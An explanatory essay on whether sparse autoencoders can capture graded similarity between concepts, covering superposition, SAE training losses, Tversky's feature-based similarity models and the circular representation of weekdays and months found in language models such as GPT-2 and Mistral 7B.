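# Can sparse autoencoders represent graded similarity between concepts?

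## What a sparse autoencoder does and what graded similarity is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal states of a larger one as sums of a few recurring parts. Its main use is in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The current ideas behind the method come from work on language models between 2022 and 2024, and the method has since moved into practical use. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) mentions debugging deployed networks and searching for candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

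Concepts, however, resemble one another to different degrees. Wednesday is closer to Thursday than to Sunday, and most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A list of parts does not obviously contain such facts, even when every part has a good label. Whether an SAE can represent them depends on how the larger network stores concepts and on what the SAE's training rewards.

### Activations and directions

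A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and changes that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A single number in an activation seldom has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

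The alternative is to look for directions that cut across the individual entries. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that SAE research took over. They split it into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features, each of which makes sense without reference to the others. Linearity means that every feature has a direction w, and that an activation with several features present is their weighted sum:

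x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1 in this input, and so on. A feature may be a complicated function of the text; only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The classic example comes from word embeddings, vectors that represent single words, where king − man + woman is close to queen. Elhage and colleagues add that a typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if that feature is a direction.

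Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase to 1976, when cognitive scientists used it for the idea that people place numbers along a mental line. They found 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which networks represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

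Much also depends on what the researcher assumes the features are. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to the activations, distinguished white pieces from black with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, wrote that its definition had conflated the claim that each feature has a single dimension with the claim that features add and scale as vectors do. He considered the second claim more fundamental, and it allows features to have several dimensions. He suggested that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature. Neighbouring values of such a feature have nearly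 parallel vectors, so concepts that are close in meaning point in similar directions.

### Superposition

A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and language models appear to use far more features than that. Superposition is the proposed explanation: the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

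cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If the cosines between directions can be small instead of exactly zero, the number of directions that fit into the space grows exponentially with its dimension d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the number is still exponential when a linear map must also be able to read the features back.

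Overlap has a cost, which shows when one tries to read a single feature. If all directions have length 1, the dot product of the activation with w₁ gives

w₁ · x = f₁ + f₂ cos(w₁, w₂) + f₃ cos(w₁, w₃) + …

Every term after f₁ is interference from other features. If features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, few of these terms are nonzero for a given input, and a nonlinear step that cuts off small values can remove most of the remaining interference.

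Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that had to compress five synthetic features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

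The pentagon shows that a positive cosine between two feature directions is not, by itself, evidence that the concepts are alike. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.31; for arrows that are not neighbours, it is about −0.81. Each of the five features therefore has two near neighbours and two distant ones, although the features are arbitrary synthetic quantities with no shared meaning. The neighbours overlap because five directions are crowded into a plane.

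This is less of a problem in larger spaces. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.04 in size (one divided by the square root of 512), so a value of 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But training does not place directions at random, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Some researchers had offered near-zero cosines between unrelated concepts as evidence of orderly structure, but Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors have them too.

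### From an activation to a sparse code

If activations really are sums of sparse features, one can try to work backwards from the sums to the parts. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap way of doing it. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

where E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is the code. It has m entries, with m usually much larger than d, and each entry is the value of one latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

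x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, by convention of length 1, and together these directions form the dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) distinguishes two terms that older papers use interchangeably. A *feature* is something the network itself uses, while a *latent* is a unit that the SAE has learned, which may not correspond to a feature.

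Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent values. Without it, the problem would have no unique solution, because with more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations add up to the same activation. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ gives sparser codes but loses information, while a low λ gives a closer reconstruction from latents that are harder to interpret. The penalty also tends to shrink the values that stay above zero, which is a drawback if we want to read degrees from them.

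Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. Later versions mostly change how the code becomes sparse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the dictionary has to reconstruct.

| Version | What sets it apart |
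|---|---|
| L1 | The penalty in the formula above pushes most latent values to zero. |
| TopK | The K largest latent values for each activation stay, and all others become zero. |
| BatchTopK | K is only an average over a batch of activations, so one activation may use more latents than another. |
| JumpReLU | Every latent has its own learned threshold, and values below it become zero. |
| Matryoshka | The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary, which favours general latents early in the list. |

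The choice affects any similarity measure that counts shared latents. Bolik and colleagues note that under TopK, a new latent can become active only if another drops out. The latents active for "yellow shovel" therefore cannot include all those active for "shovel" plus one for "yellow".

None of the versions contains a term that compares two activations with each other. Training rewards reconstructing each activation separately, so any similarity between concepts that survives is a by-product. For the reconstructions, at least, the triangle inequality limits how much distances can change. The distance between two reconstructions x̂ and ŷ differs from the distance between the originals x and y by at most the sum of the two reconstruction errors, measured as plain distances. If neither error exceeds 1, two activations 3 units apart have reconstructions between 1 and 5 units apart, and two activations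 8 units apart have reconstructions between 6 and 10 units apart. The first pair therefore stays closer together than the second, but pairs 3 and 4 units apart could switch order. As reconstruction improves, it preserves coarse differences in similarity before fine ones.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that an SAE which reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the activations somewhere in its code. They leave open whether it does so in a form that anyone can use. An SAE can preserve similarity in its reconstruction without making that similarity readable from the code, and the loss directly rewards only reconstruction.

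### Three standards of similarity

Graded similarity is similarity that comes in degrees, unlike category membership, where an item either belongs or doesn't. It requires at least an ordering that determines, for three items a, b and c, whether a is more like b or more like c. Researchers have taken this ordering from three different sources.

Graded similarity is easiest to check for concepts that have an agreed order in the world, because anyone can look up the right answer. Thursday is one step from Wednesday and Sunday is three, counting the shorter way round the week. Temperatures lie along a line. Bhalla and colleagues found curved, low-dimensional shapes (manifolds) for several such concepts in a language model's activations, where nearby points have similar meanings. Most concepts have no agreed order, so they can't be checked this way.

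Human judgement covers many more concepts. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people how typical an item is of its category, and the robin and penguin example comes from that work. People's judgements need not match an objective order. Saturday and Monday are each one day from Sunday, but someone who works Monday to Friday might say Sunday is more like Saturday.

A third standard is the distances between the model's own activations. The SAE learned from these activations, but the distances between them can disagree with both of the other standards. They also depend on the measure. Among the activations (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1), the first is closest to (3, 0) by cosine similarity, because the two point the same way, but closest to (1, 1) by ordinary distance. If length represents the intensity of a feature, as in the linear picture, ordinary distance reflects how strongly a concept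 is present and cosine similarity ignores it.

A code can meet one of these standards and miss another. Bolik and colleagues measured similarity by the overlap between sets of active latents, and found that it followed the model's own cosine similarities more closely than human typicality ratings. Whether this is a failure depends on what the SAE is for. An SAE is supposed to describe a network, so if the network does not place robins closer to "bird" than penguins, an accurate SAE will not either, and agreement with human ratings would be a reason for suspicion. The same result is a shortcoming for someone who wants to use the latents as a vocabulary of human concepts. A fair test of the SAE therefore has to measure similarity in the activations as well as in the code, because a mismatch with human ratings may already be present in the network.

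### The case against a list of independent concepts

The concern that sparse codes cannot represent graded similarity is strongest for an ideal dictionary, in which each concept has exactly one latent and all decoder directions are orthogonal. Wednesday then activates one latent at strength 1, Thursday another, and Sunday a third. Any two of these codes are √2 apart, have a cosine similarity of 0, and share no active latent. Shuffling the seven day names among the seven latents would leave every distance unchanged. A reader can tell from the labels "Wednesday" and "Thursday" that the days are neighbours, but only by already knowing the order of the week.

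Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses an older example of a code with one unit for every pair of a colour and a shape. A red circle and a red square share no units in this code, but they would share the unit for red in a code with separate units for colours and shapes. Olah adds that a linear probe could still pick out "red" from the first code by adding up all the red units, but that it would be wrong to say that the code has a feature for red. Likewise, if similarity appears only after a researcher has grouped the items, a successful probe shows little more than that the code keeps the items distinct.

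The sparsity penalty can make matters worse by favoring latents that merge properties that occur together. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are directions of length 1 at right angles. Two separate latents, each at strength 1, give a penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Bussmann and colleagues describe this incentive, which applies even where the model represents the properties independently. Merging brings the code closer to one latent per pair, and the shared "red" latent is no longer active.

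The premise that features are fully independent is stronger than the linear representation hypothesis requires. Under superposition, the features cannot all be orthogonal. The SAE's loss does not require orthogonal decoder directions either. The latents for Wednesday and Thursday can have similar directions, and the "red triangle" latent in the example has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for red. If the network itself represented each weekday with one orthogonal direction of equal strength and nothing else, the weekday activations would also be equally far apart, and the SAE would have lost none of the network's similarity structure. The worry applies when the network does arrange its concepts by similarity but the list of latents, read one label at a time, does not show it.

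## Three ways a sparse code can carry similarity

The ideal dictionary that lost the order of the days of the week had orthogonal decoder directions and a single, separate latent for each concept. Both assumptions are needed to remove all similarity. Concepts can still be similar to different degrees if they share latents, even when all the directions are orthogonal, or if they have separate latents whose directions are not orthogonal.

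### Orthogonal, linearly independent, statistically independent

People often call the parts of a sparse code "independent", which can mean three different things.

Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so that their dot product is 0.

A set of directions is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is a weaker condition than orthogonality. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but they are linearly independent because neither is a multiple of the other. Adding (0, 1) makes the set linearly dependent, because (0, 1) = 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (1, 0). A d-dimensional space can have at most d linearly independent directions, so a dictionary with more latents than dimensions cannot be linearly independent as a whole, although the few latents active on a single input may well be.

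Whether two latents are statistically independent doesn't depend on the angle between their decoder directions. They are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of the other. Suppose a "bird" latent is active on 1 per cent of tokens and a "flies" latent on 2 per cent. If they were independent, they would be active together on 0.02 per cent of tokens. In real text they would presumably coincide far more often, and their decoder directions could still be exactly orthogonal.

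### The inner product of two reconstructions

Let z and z′ be the codes of two activations, and x̂ and ŷ their reconstructions. Subtracting the bias b from both leaves two weighted sums of decoder directions:

(x̂ − b) · (ŷ − b) = (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …) · (z′₁d₁ + z′₂d₂ + …)

Multiplying out gives a term zᵢz′ⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) for every choice of a latent i from one code and a latent j from the other. Where i and j are the same latent, dᵢ · dᵢ = 1, because decoder directions have length 1. Collecting those terms separately gives

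(x̂ − b) · (ŷ − b) = Σᵢ zᵢz′ᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

The sum over i alone is the shared term. A latent contributes to it only if it is active in both codes, and contributes more if its values are high. The sum over pairs of different latents is the angle term, which weights each pair by the cosine between its two directions. Similarity can therefore come from which latents two codes share, how strongly those latents are active, or the angles between the directions of different latents. We convert the inner product to a cosine similarity by dividing it by the lengths of x̂ − b and ŷ − b. Each length is the square root of the same formula with both codes set equal.

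Removing the bias matters because a large offset common to all inputs makes every pair look alike. Suppose two codes each have one active latent at strength 1, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the bias is b = (0, 0, 3). The full reconstructions are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine is 0.9, compared with 0 when the bias is removed.

If the directions are orthogonal, the angle term is zero and the cosine between two reconstructions equals the cosine between their codes, so the codes alone are enough to compute the similarity. However, latent values are never negative, so the shared term can't be negative either, and only the angle term can make two reconstructions point in opposite directions.

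In a dictionary that is close to orthogonal but not exactly so, the angle term can still be large because it sums over so many pairs of latents. Suppose two codes each have 50 active latents, all at strength 1, with none in common. The shared term is 0, and the angle term is the sum of 2,500 cosines. If the cosines are about 0.04 in size with random signs, as for random directions in 512 dimensions, they mostly cancel, and the cosine between the two reconstructions is also around 0.04 in size. But if every cosine is +0.04, which happens when all the directions lean slightly towards one common axis, the reconstructions have a cosine of 0.68.

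### Birds: shared latents and their values

Suppose a dictionary has five orthogonal latents, for "bird", "flies", "small", "hunts" and "swims", and every active latent has the value 1. Three birds have these codes:

- robin: bird, flies, small
- hawk: bird, flies, hunts
- penguin: bird, swims

Robin and hawk share two latents, so their inner product is 2. Both codes have length √3, so the cosine is 2 / (√3 × √3) = 0.67. Robin and penguin share only the "bird" latent. The penguin's code has length √2, so the cosine is 1 / (√3 × √2) = 0.41. The robin's code is therefore more similar to the hawk's than to the penguin's, even though all the directions in this dictionary are orthogonal.

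A simpler measure, active-set overlap, depends only on which latents are active (above zero). It is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either, which Bolik and colleagues call Jaccard similarity. Robin and hawk share two of the four latents active in either code, and robin and penguin share one of four.

If the network represented penguins as less bird-like, an SAE might halve the penguin's "bird" value. This would lower the penguin's cosine similarity with the robin but leave their overlap unchanged, because "bird" would still be above zero.

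| Pair | Cosine | Active-set overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and hawk | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Robin and penguin | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Robin and penguin, "bird" halved in penguin | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A test that uses only active sets will therefore miss any similarity that the code carries in its values.

The same codes can order the birds sensibly among themselves and still make the penguin look like a more typical bird than the robin. If the word "bird" activates only the "bird" latent, its cosine is 0.58 with the robin and 0.71 with the penguin, because the penguin has fewer other active latents. Halving the penguin's "bird" value lowers its cosine to 0.45, below the robin's, but the overlaps remain one third for the robin and one half for the penguin.

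Neither measure reflects overall activation strength. If three inputs activate only a "loud" latent, at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, each pair has a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 1.

### Weekdays: angles between directions

Imagine seven directions of length 1 evenly spaced on a circle, with one latent for each day, active at strength 1 on that day only. Any two of these codes share nothing. Their shared term is 0, and so is their active-set overlap. The angle term has a single entry, the cosine between the two days' directions, and neighbouring days are 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart:

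| Distance between days | Cosine between directions | Active-set overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.62 | 0 |
| Two days | −0.22 | 0 |
| Three days | −0.90 | 0 |

The reconstructions preserve the order of the week perfectly, but the order can't be recovered from the codes without the decoder directions. The circle is an idealisation, though some language models arrange the weekdays in roughly this way. No two of the seven latents' directions are orthogonal, at most two can be linearly independent because they all lie in a plane, and the latents are statistically dependent because only one is active at a time.

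A different dictionary can produce the same similarity through shared latents. For example, four latents whose directions point right, up, left and down can replace the seven. If Sunday is at the far right of the circle and Monday and Tuesday follow anticlockwise, Sunday activates "right" at 1, Monday activates "right" at 0.62 and "up" at 0.78, and Tuesday activates "up" at 0.97 and "left" at 0.22. The reconstructed points are the same as before, so the cosines between them are too. But the 0.62 between Sunday and Monday now comes entirely from the shared "right" latent. The 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday is 0.76 from the shared "up" latent minus 0.14 because "right" and "left" point in opposite directions. How the similarity divides between the shared term and the angle term therefore depends on the dictionary and is not determined by the network's activations.

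The L1 penalty is 1λ for each day with one latent per day, compared with about 1.41λ for Monday with four latents. No exact reconstruction of a point at distance 1 can have a penalty below 1λ, because directions of length 1 with values adding up to less than 1 can't sum to a vector of length 1. If an SAE has enough latents, the penalty therefore pushes training toward a separate latent for every day, which moves similarity out of the shared latents and into the angles between latent directions.

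The angles are also the hardest of the three places to interpret, because crowding and likeness both contribute to the angle term. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, crowding accounted for the whole term.

### Similarity as a comparison of features

Psychologists had worked out how discrete features can produce degrees of likeness long before anyone trained an SAE. In the 1970s, most of them represented objects as points in a space and treated dissimilarity as distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected that this may suit colours and tones but that faces, countries and personalities seem better described by many qualitative features than by a few dimensions. He represented each object as a set of features and proposed the contrast model:

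S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that objects a and b have in common, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is; in the simplest case it adds up a weight for each feature. The numbers θ, α and β set how much each part counts. Tversky also gave a version that stays between 0 and 1, the ratio model:

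S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A)]

If α and β are both 1 and every feature has the same weight, this is active-set overlap.

To test the contrast model, Tversky asked 48 people to rate the similarity of 12 vehicles, two at a time, and another 40 to list each vehicle's characteristic features. The number of features two vehicles shared correlated with their rated similarity at 0.68. Adding the number of features that only one of them had raised the correlation to 0.72, and weighting each feature by how many people had mentioned it raised it to 0.87. Unweighted lists of features therefore predicted a good part of people's graded judgements. The improvement from weighting is some reason to expect that the values of latents matter, as well as which latents are active.

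Tversky's treatment of typicality avoids the odd result for the word "bird" because he compared an item with the members of its category instead of with the category's label. In the bird example, the robin shares two latents with the hawk and one with the penguin, so it scores three. The hawk also scores three and the penguin two, so the penguin is the least typical. Tversky reports that the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis had used such a count in 1975, with features that people listed for 20 objects in each of six categories. Its rank correlations with people's typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

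Sets of features can also represent continuous quantities. For tones that differ only in loudness, Tversky suggested nested sets, in which each tone has all the features of the softer ones and some more. For tones that differ only in pitch, he suggested a chain of overlapping sets. The days of the week can be represented in a similar way with seven orthogonal latents, each active for three neighbouring days, so that Wednesday activates the latents centred on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Days one apart then share two latents, days two apart share one, and days three apart share none, for overlaps of 0.50, 0.20 and 0. The active sets now reflect the order of the week, but this code uses three active latents per day and seven dimensions instead of two.

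### Additive clustering

Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie worked in the opposite direction, from similarity judgements to features. Their additive clustering model, which they published in full in 1979, represents a set of objects by clusters that may overlap, each with a weight. As Arabie and Carroll (1980), in *MAPCLUS*, describe it, the predicted similarity of two objects is the sum of the weights of all clusters that contain both, plus a constant:

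sᵢⱼ = w₁pᵢ₁pⱼ₁ + w₂pᵢ₂pⱼ₂ + … + c

where pᵢ₁ is 1 if object i belongs to cluster 1 and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from the constant, this is the shared term of an SAE with orthogonal directions whose latents have only two settings: latent k is either off or at strength √wₖ. Tversky showed that his contrast model reduces to essentially the same form if all objects are equally salient.

Tversky reproduces an early result of Shepard and Arabie's, from people's judgements of how similar the numbers 0 to 9 are as abstract quantities. He lists the nine clusters with the largest weights, of which four contain the number 2:

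| Cluster | Weight | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 0.305 | powers of two |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.202 | very small numbers |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.175 | small nonzero numbers |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.146 | smallish numbers |

The numbers 2 and 1 appear together in three of these clusters, whose weights add up to 0.523. The sum is 0.451 for 2 and 4, 0.321 for 2 and 3, and 0.305 for 2 and 8. None of the nine clusters contains both 2 and 9. The full solution had ten more clusters with smaller weights, so these sums are partial, but they already show a graded ordering that reflects both closeness in size and arithmetic. By this measure 2 is closer to 4 than to 3, which would not be true on a single number line.

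The full solution accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, but this is less impressive given that the model used 19 clusters to fit only the 45 possible pairs of ten numbers. Such similarity judgements also do not determine a unique list of features. Arabie and Carroll's newer algorithm fitted one of Shepard and Arabie's data sets almost as well with half as many clusters.

*Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) points out that features that are either present or absent also leave out degree. The paper keeps sparse features but gives each object a non-negative number on each dimension, and models the similarity of two objects as the dot product of their vectors. This formula is the shared term with values in place of presence or absence, and it has no angle term.

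### What a fixed code and a fixed measure leave out

Dot products, cosines and active-set overlap are symmetric, but human similarity judgements often aren't. When Tversky asked 69 students which of two statements they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. In a separate experiment, students gave higher similarity ratings on average when the less prominent country of a pair came first. Tversky's explanation is that people give more weight to the features of whichever object they are asked about, so α is larger than β. The ratio model can produce such an asymmetry from the same bird codes. With α = 1 and β = 0, it gives the penguin a similarity of 1/2 to the robin, and the robin a similarity of 1/3 to the penguin.

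Similarity judgements also depend on context. When Tversky asked subjects which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent Hungary. Tversky argued that features gain weight when they help to sort the objects being compared into groups. An SAE code could reproduce such a shift only if someone reweighted its latents for each comparison. So when a code disagrees with human judgements, the problem may be the similarity measure rather than the latents.

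*On the similarity of features* raises a more basic objection to Tversky's model. It argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features beforehand or apart from a context. In the bird example, anyone who lists "flies" for both the robin and the hawk has already judged them alike in that respect. An SAE partly avoids this circularity because its training involves no judgement of similarity, but the circularity can return when a researcher chooses which latents to count.

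Despite these objections, orthogonal directions do not, in principle, rule out graded similarity. This holds even when the latents do not tend to occur together, unlike "bird" and "flies". If three orthogonal latents take all eight combinations of on and off equally often, their values are statistically independent. An input with all three active still has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an input that has two of them active, and 0.58 with an input that has only one.

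## How language models arrange the days of the week

The weekday example, with its seven evenly spaced directions, simplified an arrangement that researchers have found in trained models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search two openly available language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for concepts that need more than one dimension. Their results are therefore evidence about both how the network arranges the weekdays and how much of that arrangement an SAE keeps.

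### When a feature needs two dimensions

Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane when plotted together, so a two-dimensional plot proves little. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names.
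- The parts never occur together. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has an axis of its own.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it. A circle is irreducible partly because each coordinate of a point narrows down the other, however the axes are turned. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0, and a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0 must have a vertical coordinate of 1 or −1. A circle also has no lower-dimensional part to split off, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

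Seven exact points on a circle would fail the strict definition, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the inputs. Real activations are scattered, and in practice Engels and colleagues use two scores that come in degrees. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one reveals about the other) and the minimum is over all rotations. They estimate it by trying 1,000 angles. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around some line. The band's half-width is usually a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line, which would give seven exact points an index of 0.29. An irreducible feature has a high separability index, despite the name, and a low mixture index.

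Both scores describe only the statistics of the activations. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate matter.

### Finding the circles with an SAE

As in the weekday example, the sparsity penalty favours many latents spread around a circle over a few that have to be active together. Engels and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with ten latents on artificial points from a single circle. The SAE spread its decoder directions around the whole circle and used only some of them for each point. The data determined the plane that the latents shared but not their directions within it, so the individual latents were partly arbitrary.

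This suggested a search in three steps:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. In Mistral 7B, the researchers linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster.
2. Compute the code of each activation as usual, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and reconstruct from what remains. Skip activations for which no latent in the cluster is active.
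3. Find the directions in which these partial reconstructions vary most, their principal components. Plot pairs of components and inspect the plots by eye, or score them with the two indices.

On the idealised circle, step 1 would link the days of the week in a chain. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so they stay linked. Days two apart have a cosine of −0.22 and no direct link, but Monday still connects to Wednesday through Tuesday. In Mistral 7B, the weekday cluster appeared for a middle range of thresholds. Lower thresholds merged almost all latents, and higher ones left each latent on its own. Later work on Llama 3.1, however, found that grouping latents by angle worked poorly.

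Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters produced circles, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. In a ranking of all the clusters by a combination of the two indices, the weekday cluster came 9th, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th. The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component is a general intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

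Researchers found circles for weekdays and months at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday and a "winter" region between December and January. They looked at roughly 2,000 of the 2,700 Mistral clusters and saw no other obviously irreducible feature. They could not tell whether few such features exist, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering misses them.

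Even a reconstruction from a single cluster of latents preserves the order of the days of the week. The search still needed the decoder directions twice, first to group the latents and then to turn their values back into points.

### Moving the day inside the model

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven intervals. They did the same for the months. The table gives the number of correct answers.

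| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle but does about as well as guessing when it has to calculate with them, so a model can represent the order of the week without being able to use it for arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If "Monday" moves to Friday's position in the prompt above, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. They ran 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured how far the model's scores shifted from the old answer to the new one. In early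 layers, changing the day's position on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane the SAE found worked nearly as well as a plane fitted for the purpose. The average difference between the scores for the old and new answers was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. When the researchers applied the same two planes to layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted one 0.03.

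These swaps show that the position on the circle determines which day the model works with. They don't show that closeness on the circle matters, because a model that stored the days in a scrambled order would respond to the same swaps. Engels and colleagues ran two further experiments that are relevant to closeness. In the first, they moved the point to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle at layer 5 of Mistral 7B, and concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day. In the second, they gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next.

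Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a reason to doubt Engels and colleagues' further claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the earlier models, and also found circles at the token that names the day or month. But the model combines the day or month with the interval at a later token, around layer 18, and they found no weekday or month circle there. Instead, the model adds ordinary numbers. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. A circle for the answer appeared reliably only from about layers 22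 to 25.

The two sets of results are compatible if the circle stores which day the prompt names and a separate mechanism does the addition. Engels and colleagues intervened on the day's token, mostly before the model had copied the information elsewhere. Their interventions show that the model uses the information in the circle, but not that it adds by moving around the circle.

### Does superposition explain the order?

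The superposition hypothesis explains overlap between directions by the model having more features than dimensions. In *SAE Feature Geometry Is Outside the Superposition Hypothesis*, a post he wrote at Apollo Research, Jake Mendel (2024) argued that this can't account for the weekday circle. He imagines someone building a working copy of an activation space from a description. The description covers what each feature means and when it is active, but specifies the directions only as a random set, larger than the number of dimensions. The copy would have a direction for every weekday, but the builder would have no reason to put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Giving the builder the decoder matrix would solve the problem, but Mendel does not accept a matrix that nobody understands as an explanation.

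His argument depends on the order of the days, not on whether their directions are similar. Crowding could force seven directions into one plane, as it did with the five arbitrary features of the pentagon. But seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and only one of those is the order of the week. The twelve months can be arranged in about 20 million ways.

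The argument is strongest against the simplest version of superposition, in which features are independent. Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations change how features are arranged. Some correlated features merged into one, and anticorrelated features tended to share a small subspace when dimensions were scarce. That might explain why the weekdays share a plane, since a token names only one day, but it wouldn't explain their order. Mendel also allows for correlations, but claims that superposition leaves no important structure beyond them.

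A reviewer of Mendel's post agreed with most of it but objected that this allowance was "giving the entire game away", because a full table of correlations between features is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. If so, anyone with the table could reconstruct the circle, and the theory would cover the order of the days after all.

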